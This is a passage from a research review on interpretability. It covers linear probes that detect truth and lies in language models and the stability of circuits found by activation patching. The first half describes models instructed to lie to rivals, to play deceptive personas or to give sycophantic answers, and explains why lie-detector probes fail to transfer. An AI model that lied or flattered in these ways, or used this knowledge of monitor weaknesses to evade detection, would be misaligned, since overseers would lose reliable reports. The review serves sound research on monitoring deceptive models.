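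The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the second kind of probe had about twice as many training examples. The prompt also states the bit, so the probe may just be reading a copy of it. To check this, Jayabahu made the model work out the bit by comparing two quantities. A probe trained on both roles stayed at chance through layer 16 and reached 1.000 deeper in the network, which is evidence against copying. However, the model in this test lied to rivals only about half the time.

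Aliasing makes a reversed reading possible but doesn't guarantee it. Probes trained on ally prompts scored 0.815 and 0.969 on two other models that had learned to give rivals the same answer whatever the bit was. Aliasing also may not explain the low scores in other work. Jayabahu quotes a study by Taufeeque and colleagues in which the mean AUROC outside the training domain fell to 0.376 across four models after reinforcement learning, but Jayabahu didn't test whether aliasing was the cause.

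Comparisons between conditions can also mislead if the researcher trains a new probe for each one. Jayabahu instructed Llama-3.1-8B to lie to rivals, using 14 different wordings. Probes retrained for each wording had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000, while a single probe trained on a reference wording stayed between 0.875 and 1.000. For one wording, both probes were perfect on allies, but on the same rival prompts the retrained probe scored 0.080 and the fixed probe 0.986. However, a fixed probe did worse when the model had to infer the bit, falling to 0.282 while retrained probes reached 1.000.

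Role-play data can also confound falsehood with the prompt, as von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues found in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026). They asked three models factual questions, once with an ordinary assistant prompt and once with a prompt for one of 15 personas, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. Answers were true under the assistant prompt and false under the persona prompts. Most of the eight kinds of probe they took from earlier work scored between 0.86 and 0.94 on Llama-3.3-70B, but a probe could have achieved this just by distinguishing the two kinds of prompt.

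The team placed both answers after the same persona prompt. One probe fell from 0.901 to 0.328 and another from 0.862 to 0.438, while two others hardly changed. If the prompt only added a constant to the score, as in the table above, the constant would cancel between the two answers and no probe would fall below chance. Compliance is a better explanation, because the persona prompt calls for a false answer.

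To test this, the team asked for sums in a required format. For example, when the model had to use square brackets, its options for 7 + 6 were "(13)", which is correct but breaks the rule, and "[11]", which is wrong but follows it. On Llama-3.3-70B, all but one of the earlier probes scored below chance. The remaining probe scored 0.956, but its readings had been reversed on the original persona data.

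The team then trained a new probe on simple facts, adding questions that came with an instruction to give the wrong answer. They labelled the answers by whether they were factually correct, so truth and compliance no longer always coincided. The new probe's AUROC was 1.000 on the format test and 0.976 on the persona answers, compared with 0.105 and 0.885 for a similar probe trained without these questions. The improvement on the persona answers is better evidence, because the team had designed the training set to pass the format test.

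The persona figure is an average, so it too can hide failures. On Gemma 3 27B, the new probe averaged 0.900 but scored 0.693 for a wizard from the Harry Potter books. Other aliases probably remain. On Gemma 4 31B, one of the earlier probes scored at least 0.99 on all three of the team's tests for known aliases but only 0.171 on the persona answers.

### One general direction or several?

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested whether probes transfer across a wider range of domains on Llama-3.3-70B. They trained probes on five types of truth: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. They also used *sycophantic* lies, in which the model changes its answer to agree with the user, and statements that follow the instruction "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world".

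Each probe scored above 0.95 on its own domain. Probes for the five types of truth also transferred well to one another, but they scored only about 0.55 on the sycophantic lies and the dishonest-person statements. A probe trained on the dishonest-person statements scored about 0.28 on the five types. But a single probe trained on all the domains did well on every one.

The model may have a general truth direction that narrow training misses because other features predict the labels equally well. Or it may have several directions that broad training combines. Suppose the truth of statements about geography appears in one coordinate of the activation, arithmetic in another and fiction in a third, and each coordinate is zero outside its own domain. A probe with equal weights on all three would identify true statements perfectly in all three domains, although the model has no general truth direction.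 Llama-3.3-70B's activations have 8,192 coordinates, which is enough for many domain-specific directions. Joint training would succeed under either explanation, so its success doesn't show which is correct.

After the dishonest-person instruction, Ying and colleagues count true statements as lies because the user expects false ones, so the labels may account for much of the reversal to 0.28. The jointly trained probe also has to rank true statements higher in ordinary prompts and false ones higher after this instruction, so it can't be measuring literal truth. It may be measuring something closer to compliance. Von Klinski and colleagues label comparable cases by the facts instead, and their probe also did very well on the same model. Since a linear probe can fit either definition, a good fit is weak evidence that the model represents truth as the labels define it.

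A more informative test is to leave one domain out of the training set. A probe that has found a general direction should still work on that domain, while one that has summed separate directions should do about as well as chance. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports this test for probes that predict whether a model's answer is correct. In every domain tested, probes trained on all the other tasks did substantially worse on the target task. This favours separate directions, but the probes may instead have relied on a feature that tracks correctness in the training tasks and not in the target.

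Success on a new domain is easier to interpret. Von Klinski and colleagues trained their probe only on cities, translations and chemical symbols, yet in all three models it averaged at least 0.900 on the persona answers, which covered subjects such as astrology, medicine and history. At least some of what the probe measures therefore carries over to new topics. The training set covered few topics, so separating truth from compliance seems to have mattered more than the range of topics.

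Erasing directions from a model's activations can test whether all domains share a single truth direction. Ying and colleagues removed everything that a linear probe could use to detect truth in one domain, then trained new probes on the others. The new probes remained perfect on their own domains and transferred to some of the others but not all. If all domains shared a single direction, the new probes would have failed everywhere. Ying and colleagues conclude that general, partly shared and domain-specific directions coexist. The evidence is strong that there is more than one direction but weaker that any is fully general, because they found their general directions by joint training, which could have combined several separate ones.

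Researchers also compare directions by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) compares directions for correct answers on three tasks in five models. No cosine was above 0.31 and most were within 0.17 of zero. These low cosines don't establish that the probes measure different things, because the cosine ignores how much the activations vary along each coordinate. For example, two probes with weights (1, 10) and (1, −10) have a cosine of −0.98, but if the coordinates are uncorrelated and have variances of 1 and 0.0001, the probes' readings have a correlation of +0.98.

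Ying and colleagues correct for this with a weighted cosine,

$$\frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}},$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the activations in the test data. This is simply the correlation between the two probes' readings on those data. It accounted for 98% of the variation in AUROC between domains, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. Two probes can therefore measure the same thing on one dataset and different things on another, because the covariance depends on the input distribution.

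Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, tried to improve transfer by limiting the information a probe can use. They had Llama 3.2-3B answer questions as deceptive personas, such as a spin doctor, and honest ones, such as a whistleblower. They averaged the activations for each persona and found the three directions along which the averages differed most. They did the same for sycophantic personas and their opposites. For most pairs of training and test datasets, probes that used only the coordinates along these three directions transferred better than ordinary probes, although some did worse on the dataset they were trained on.

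This fits the idea that ordinary probes pick up features peculiar to their training data. But the sycophancy datasets fell into two clusters, and probes transferred well within each cluster and poorly between them, which suggests there is more than one kind of sycophancy. Some test sets were also very small. With 22 examples, an AUROC of 0.8 has a standard error of about 0.1.

A single probe seems to be a poor choice in practice. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compares 2,000 deception probes and attributes 70.6% of the variance in their performance to the design of the system prompt. The best single probe improved the AUROC by 0.032, while matching a probe to each type of deception improved it by 0.108. The 0.108 improvement is an upper limit because it comes from choosing probes after seeing their results.

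### Reading a property and using it

Even a probe that worked on every dataset would show only that the property can be read from the activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, points out that later layers may never use it. To find out whether they do, researchers have to change the activation along the probe's direction and see whether the output changes.

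In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) tested whether Llama-2-7B uses the directions that probes find for people's birth years. An ordinary least-squares probe predicted birth years with a mean squared error of 0.067, on a scale where they have a variance of 1. For a *ridge* probe, which penalises large weights, the error was 0.25. The team then took pairs of people and replaced one person's activation along the probe's direction with the other's. If the model used that direction, its prediction should have moved towards the second person's decade of birth. With the ordinary probe, the error in matching that decade was 13.7, the same as with no intervention. With the ridge probe it fell to 7.1, close to the 6.4 they achieved with a direction chosen for its effect on the output.

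The formula for the weights explains the difference. Along each principal component of the activations (a set of directions in which they vary independently of one another, in the sense of being uncorrelated), the weight is

$$w = \frac{\mathrm{cov}(v, y)}{\sigma_v^2 + \lambda/n},$$

where $v$ is the activation along that component, $\sigma_v^2$ its variance, $y$ the birth year, $n$ the number of examples and $\lambda$ the penalty. An ordinary probe has $\lambda = 0$. Even if a component has nothing to do with birth year, its covariance in a finite sample won't be exactly zero. The resulting weight is typically about $\sigma_y/(\sigma_v\sqrt{n})$, so a component that varies 100 times less gets a weight 100 times larger. The penalty prevents this by keeping the denominator away from zero.

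The ordinary probe's low error was partly due to overfitting. The team measured the error on the same 8,000 prompts they used to fit the probe's 4,096 weights, and fitting that many weights would remove about half of the error even if the activations were unrelated to birth year. But they found a similar gap in a small transformer for which they could list every input of up to eight symbols, so sampling error can't be the whole explanation.

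A probe can also combine features that the model uses with features that it doesn't. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) examined a truth probe on Gemma-2-9B, with the model instructed to give false answers. The study used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents each activation as a sum of a few features from a learned set of 16,384. Only 12 of the 100 features most closely aligned with the probe were also among the 100 that most affected the model's choice between "True" and "False", as measured by the model's gradients.

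Removing features on both lists changed the model's answer for 13% of statements with 16 features and 27% with 54. Removing features that only the probe relied on changed 6% of answers, and removing random features changed 1%. When the team chose the features on one half of the data and tested them on the other, the gap narrowed, with shared features changing 12% of answers and probe-only features 8.5%.

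Part of the mismatch arises because alignment with the probe doesn't account for how active each feature is. A feature's contribution depends on its spread as well as its weight, as in the earlier example of the four equal gradients. When Tiwari and colleagues chose 16 features using both spread and weight, removing them changed 17.6% of answers. Removing the 16 features most closely aligned with the probe changed 6.1%.

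Interventions also provide evidence on whether the general truth direction is a mixture of domain-specific ones. Ying and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B along general and domain-specific directions while it answered factual questions, and measured the log-probability of the correct answer minus that of a wrong one. Domain-specific directions raised this difference by 0.05 on average, while the general direction lowered it by 0.07. The researchers suggest that the general direction may be a mixture of specific ones, and that only the specific ones affect the output. However, the effects are small, and factual questions resemble the training data for many of the specific directions.

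An intervention can change a model's answers without changing how it handles truth. In one test by Tiwari and colleagues, removing the shared features switched 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way. Jayabahu found a similar imbalance when steering a model instructed to lie to rivals. The probe trained on both roles detected truth more accurately, but steering along the ally-trained direction changed more answers. When steering used the direction trained on both roles, the share of truthful answers varied between 37% and 52% when the true bit was 1, but stayed at zero when it was 0. The steering could simply be pushing the model towards answering "1". To show that a model uses a truth direction, an intervention would have to make the correct answer more likely whether that answer is "1" or "0".

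## Does a circuit found on a sample of prompts describe the model?

A probe can show that a model's activations contain a property, but researchers look for a circuit to explain how the model produces a behaviour. A typical result is a diagram of a few dozen connections that supposedly make a verb agree with its subject. This claim about the model's mechanism covers all prompts of that kind, but the evidence comes from patching individual prompts and averaging the results.

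### From prompts to a circuit

Circuit researchers treat a language model as a graph. Its components are mainly attention heads and MLP blocks, which process each position in the text separately. A connection runs from a component to any later component that reads its output. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat the usual search for a circuit as a problem of statistical estimation. It works like this:

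1. Collect pairs of prompts that call for different answers, such as one with a singular subject and one with a plural subject.
2. Run the model on the first prompt of a pair, but give one connection the value it would carry on the second prompt. The change in the output is that connection's effect for this pair.
3. Repeat this for every connection and every pair, and average each connection's effects over the dataset.
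4. Keep the connections with the largest average effects as the circuit.

Patching a connection on one pair of prompts gives an attribution, and averaging over pairs gives a global importance score. The circuit keeps only the connections with the largest scores, which amounts to claiming that the others don't matter. As with other averages, positive and negative effects can cancel. Patching one connection at a time also misses interactions. If either of two connections is enough to produce the answer, patching one changes nothing, so both score zero even though the model would fail if both were removed.

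Exact patching takes about two model runs for every connection and every pair. GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections, so 100 pairs take about 6.5 million runs. *Edge attribution patching* estimates the effects from gradients instead. If connection $e$ carries the value $e(x)$ on the first prompt and $e(x')$ on the second, and $m$ is the measure of the output, then

$$\Delta_e \approx \big(e(x') - e(x)\big) \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial e}(x).$$

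Two ordinary runs and one backward pass give this estimate for every connection at once. But the estimate is a first-order approximation, so it is exact only if the output responds linearly. It can miss a large effect where the output has saturated.

The *integrated-gradients* variant averages the gradient over several points between the two prompts, so it can detect changes that the gradient at the first prompt misses. The estimate is still approximate in a real network, because the most common version moves the whole input from one prompt towards the other, which changes many signals at once.

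### Resampling the prompts

Méloux and colleagues tested how much the circuit depends on the choice of prompts. They used three standard tasks and three models: GPT-2 small, the base version of Meta's Llama-3.2-1B, and a version that Meta trained to follow instructions. In indirect object identification, the model reads a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". In subject–verb agreement, it has to choose the right verb form. In Greater-Than, it has to complete a year so that it is later than one in the prompt.

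They first computed exact effects for GPT-2 small on two of the tasks. For many connections, the standard deviation of the effect across prompts was about half the mean, so these effects vary considerably from prompt to prompt even with exact patching. With edge attribution patching, which approximates the effects, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

To see how this affects the circuits, they drew 100 datasets from the original by sampling prompts with replacement (*bootstrap resampling*), so each dataset repeated some prompts and left out others. They ran the whole search on each dataset. They also tried new datasets from the same prompt generator, and paraphrased prompts. They measured overlap with the *Jaccard index*, the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. Two circuits of equal size with an index of 0.5 share two-thirds of their connections.

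| Task and model | Resampled prompts | New prompts | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-Than, Llama | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Greater-Than, Llama-Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| Indirect object, Llama | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Indirect object, Llama-Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Indirect object, GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Subject–verb, Llama | 0.66 | 0.80 | – |
| Subject–verb, Llama-Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | – |
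| Subject–verb, GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |
| **Average** | **0.561** | **0.790** | **0.799** |

For circuits of equal size, an index of 0.561 means that two circuits share about 72% of their connections. Individual results vary widely around this average, and GPT-2 small gave the same circuit for subject–verb agreement every time. The paraphrase average leaves out subject–verb agreement, which tended to give stable circuits. The averages are 0.43, 0.75 and 0.80 over the five combinations that all three tests cover.

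Méloux and colleagues suggest that the general mechanism is more robust to changes in the prompts than the individual connections are to sampling noise. But resampling is meant to imitate drawing new data, so new datasets of the same size should give about the same overlap. The large gap in overlap suggests that the two tests differed in some other way, perhaps in the size of the datasets. The difference in the circuits' accuracy also suggests this. On indirect object identification, circuits for the base Llama model disagreed with the full model on 66% of prompts in the resampling test and 15% in the test with new datasets.

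The choice of method can matter even more than the choice of prompts. For Llama-Instruct, the team compared seven versions of the search on the same data and measured each circuit's overlap with the median circuit. On Greater-Than, the overlap fell to 0.086 when the search combined the effects differently and patched in different values. The two circuits had 10 and 28 connections and shared only three, yet they disagreed with the full model almost equally often, on 20% and 19% of prompts. On indirect object identification, the lowest overlap was 0.071, but none of the seven circuits described the model well. All had at most 12 connections and disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts.

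In a wider test, the team varied several choices at once and collected 330 circuits for Greater-Than in GPT-2 small. Only 464 of the 32,491 connections appeared in any circuit, so almost 99% were absent from all of them. The circuits differed in which of the 464 they included, and the most common connection appeared in 92% of circuits.

Méloux and colleagues recommend that researchers report the average overlap across at least 100 resampled datasets, and tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if that average is above 0.8. Of the eight combinations in the table, only GPT-2 small on subject–verb agreement meets this threshold. The team studied only edge attribution patching and its variants, on three tasks with fairly rigid rules, so other methods or more open-ended behaviour could give different results. They computed exact effects only for the smallest model. They also note that instability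 doesn't prove that the data are compatible with several circuits, because sampling noise or approximation error could cause it too.

Some newer methods come with guarantees. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reruns any circuit search on many randomly thinned copies of the dataset and makes no decision about components whose membership in the circuit keeps changing between copies. Its decisions about the other components stay the same under any set of edits to the dataset, up to a fixed number. This protects against a few odd prompts, but not against a bias that runs through the whole dataset. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves that a circuit's output stays within a set tolerance of the model's throughout a continuous neighbourhood of inputs. Circuits checked only on sampled inputs were similar in size but much less robust. The proof covers only the chosen neighbourhoods, so the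 claim remains local.

### Why the scores can settle when the circuit doesn't

Each connection's average effect can be estimated from fairly few prompts. A relative standard error of 10% requires 25 pairs of prompts if the standard deviation is half the mean, and 100 pairs if it equals the mean. But which connections are included in the circuit depends on the order of the scores near the cut-off, and that order can take many more pairs to establish. Suppose two connections have average effects that differ by 5%, and the effects vary independently with a standard deviation equal to the mean. After 100 pairs, the weaker connection still scores higher about 36% of the time. Reducing this to 2.5% takes about 3,100 pairs.

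Near-ties can therefore change much of a circuit. Suppose the researcher keeps the 20 highest-scoring connections. Twelve are always well above the cut-off, and the other eight places go to whichever of 32 almost equal connections score highest. Circuits found on two datasets will have about two of those eight in common, so they will share about 14 of the roughly 26 connections that appear in either circuit, an index of 0.54. That is close to the average under resampling, even though every score could be accurate to within a few per cent.

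In that case, most of the instability is among connections of nearly equal importance. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their index counts all connections equally, and that a weighted index might reveal a stable core. A list of average effects with confidence intervals would show which connections are near the cut-off, whereas a diagram presents them all alike.

### Different circuits, one mechanism?

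*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) argues that different circuits can describe the same computation. It uses ACDC, a search method that starts with the whole model and removes connections one by one, as long as the output stays close to the original. If either of two connections is enough to produce the answer, ACDC can remove one but then has to keep the other. Small differences in the prompts can determine which one remains.

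Their main task was copying. The model reads five random words, a target word, ten more random words and the first five again, and should produce the target. The team drew the words from one of four frequency bands, ranging from rare to very common, or from a mixture, which made five conditions. They ran ACDC three times per condition on each of five Pythia models (open models for research) with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits.

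Circuits from the same band overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands, with a difference in the index of 0.013 to 0.032. For four of the models, circuits for rarer words were also larger. A researcher who compared only the circuits could conclude that the models copy rare and common words by different mechanisms. The team tested this in several ways:

- **Transfer.** They took the connections common to all five conditions and added those that ACDC had found in only one. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on the condition the connections came from and by 73 on the others. Across the models, the gain on other conditions was 81–97% of the gain on the original one. Adding random connections gained at most 3 points.
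- **A shared core.** Connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions were enough to recover nearly all of the full circuits' accuracy in every model except the smallest.
- **Repeated searches.** When they repeated the search within one band in the largest model, only 21–27% of connections appeared in all three circuits. Across all the models, circuits were about as accurate on another run's test prompts as on their own.
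- **Swapped activations.** They replaced the activation at the last position with one from a prompt in another band. In the four larger models, the output matched the other prompt's target at least 94% of the time, the same as for swaps within a band.

The swaps are the weakest evidence for a single mechanism. They worked best in late layers, such as layer 21 of 24 in the largest model, where the activation may already contain the answer. If it does, swapping the activation transfers the answer regardless of how the model computed it.

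The transfer tests are more convincing, partly because the team checked that the tests could detect a real difference. To do this, they trained small transformers on a task with two rules, in which a cue determines whether the model should copy a word from the prompt or recall one from a memorised table. In six of these models, disabling components confirmed that the model used different parts of the network for each rule. Circuits for the two rules had an overlap of 0.21, compared with 0.79 for repeated searches on the same rule, and connections specific to one rule didn't help with the other.

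A smaller study of subject–verb agreement gave similar results, with 94–99% of the gain transferring between word-frequency bands. Together, these results are good evidence that different circuits need not mean different mechanisms. The evidence that each model has only one mechanism is weaker, because a model could have several redundant routes that do the same job, and Bayat Makou and colleagues say their results don't rule this out. The circuits also weren't fully interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits for rarer words were 92% accurate on more common words, but circuits for more common words were only 72% accurate on rarer ones. The team attributes this difference to the larger size of the rare-word circuits.

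This also answers only part of the criticism by Méloux and colleagues. Their two Greater-Than circuits with three connections in common could describe the same mechanism in different ways, since both match the model about 80% of the time. But that can't explain circuits that disagree with the model on 69% of prompts. The search method may cause some of that failure. On the copying task, Bayat Makou and colleagues found that circuits from edge attribution patching with integrated gradients recovered only 2–15% of the larger models' accuracy, while ACDC circuits of the same size recovered 79–99%.

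They also found that a common way of testing circuits makes them look better than they are. Many researchers keep every outgoing connection of each component in the circuit, even connections the circuit omits. This raised the accuracy of the common core, the connections shared by all conditions, by 22 to 85 percentage points. Under a stricter test that keeps only the listed connections, the largest model's common core was far from sufficient.

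### Circuits and generalisation

Using different circuits for similar problems may be a sign that a model will generalise badly. In *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, Sun (2025) tested this by ranking all the connections by their average effect on each kind of problem, without choosing a cut-off. Sun called a model stable if the rankings were strongly correlated.

One test used Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, on addition problems with numbers of one to eight digits. The 64 combinations of lengths fell into about five groups, with similar rankings within each group. Problems with a longer first number were in a different group from problems with a longer second number, although the order doesn't affect the sum. The model's accuracy also changed with the order, in some cases by more than 20%.

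Circuit stability isn't always desirable. Adding parentheses to a logical expression that contains "and" can change its value, so a good model should process the two versions differently, and Phi-1.5 did use different circuits for them. Parentheses don't change the value of an expression that contains only "not", yet Phi-1.5 also used significantly different circuits when they were added. Its accuracy fell by 40%, a larger change than with "and".

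In another test, Sun asked two larger models to judge statements about sports. Prompting them to reason step by step raised their accuracy and the correlation between circuits found on random fifths of the data. Random fifths differ only by chance, so this test measures sampling variation, much like the bootstrap.

These results are correlational and cover only a few tasks and models. Sun also counts two circuits as different even if they carry out the same procedure, arguing that a model without duplicate mechanisms is simpler and should generalise better. But on the copying task, the largest Pythia model had the least consistent circuits and was still at least 92.9% accurate in every band, so low stability alone is weak evidence that a model will fail.

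de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, studied a larger set of models. They gave 13 models 2,000 addition and subtraction problems, written in digits and in English, Spanish and Italian words. The median accuracy was 87.4% for digits, 36.4% for English, 17.9% for Spanish and 6.8% for Italian. For each format, they used attribution patching to score individual neurons, averaged the scores over problems, and took the top 1% as the circuit.

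The overlap with the circuit for digits was 0.145 for English, 0.078 for Spanish and 0.069 for Italian, and the languages ranked in the same order by accuracy. Models with more overlap also tended to be more accurate. The correlation was 0.75 for English, 0.58 for Spanish and 0.47 for Italian, though the Italian result was not statistically significant with only 13 models.

The circuit for digits also helped predict which problems a model would solve, though it predicted failure better than success. The answer was almost always wrong when the circuit's neurons contributed little to it, and more often right, but still uncertain, when they contributed a lot. Patching the neurons directly confirmed that their causal contribution predicts whether the model solves the problem, so the result isn't just an error of the gradient approximation.

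On Llama-3.1-8B, overlap predicted accuracy at least as well as trained probes did, without needing the correct answers. But the model's uncertainty about its next token predicted accuracy about as well for English and better for Spanish and Italian. De Varda and colleagues say that they have no theory of why overlap predicts accuracy, and that two formats can use the same neurons without using the same algorithm. Noise may also explain some of the differences in overlap, because a circuit from noisier scores will overlap less with any other circuit. Comparing resampled circuits within each format would show how much of the difference is due to noise.

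### Graphs of a single prompt

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), from the AI company Anthropic, introduces a more detailed kind of circuit that describes only one prompt. The method begins by training a replacement for the model's MLP blocks. The replacement has up to 30 million features. Few are active at any point in the text, and many correspond to recognisable concepts. For an 18-layer model, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original model on 50% of test prompts.

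To explain a particular prompt, the team makes the replacement match the original exactly. They add the remaining errors back as constants, and freeze the attention patterns and the scaling factors in the normalisation steps at their values for that prompt. The features' direct effects on one another are then linear, and the effect of feature $s$ on feature $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t},$$

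where $a_s$ is how active $s$ is on this prompt and $w_{s \to t}$ is the weight between the two features. The *attribution graph* shows these effects from the words of the prompt to the output. For "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG", the graph has three main paths. They run from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", through features for the first letter of each word, to the answer.

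The error corrections and frozen values come from this prompt, so the graph may not hold for other prompts. Ameisen and colleagues compare the replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and diverges from it further away. Even on this prompt, the replacement model could produce the same outputs as the original model through different mechanisms. To check for this, the team changed features in the original model and found that the effects mostly agreed with the graphs.

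Freezing the attention patterns also means that a graph shows what information moved between words but not why it moved. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) adds an explanation of the attention patterns to the graphs. This makes the account of one prompt more complete but doesn't extend it to other prompts.

The weights in the full replacement model underlie its behaviour on many prompts, so they could in principle provide a global account. Ameisen and colleagues describe the main obstacle as *weight interference*. A model represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so its features overlap, and two features can have a large weight between them even if they are never active together. A list of the largest weights mixes real mechanisms with connections that make no difference on real text. The team used global weights to explain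 how the model adds small numbers, but for most behaviours, separating the useful weights from the interference would require knowing which features are active together, which depends on the input distribution.

### Generalising to other models

A circuit that describes one model on all relevant prompts may not exist in another. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, proposes five ways in which a mechanism in one model could correspond to a mechanism in another. The components could do the same job, appear at the same stage of training, be in similar layers, interact with other components in the same way, or occupy a similar region of weight space. Anyone who claims that "models have this circuit" should specify which of these they mean.

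Trott tested two of them on attention heads that look at the previous word. The study covered four sizes of Pythia model, each trained nine times with only the random seed changed. In nearly all cases, the heads emerged after about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens of text, and slightly earlier in larger models. The layer they emerged in varied much more, even between runs of the same size. Within this family of models, claims about when these heads form therefore generalise well, but claims about their layer do not.

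Trott identified the heads only by their attention patterns, so the study doesn't establish that they do the same job in every model. To test that, a researcher would have to patch or disable the heads in each model and compare the effects over a stated set of prompts. Trott thinks two circuits must do the same job to count as the same, but don't strictly need to correspond in any other way.
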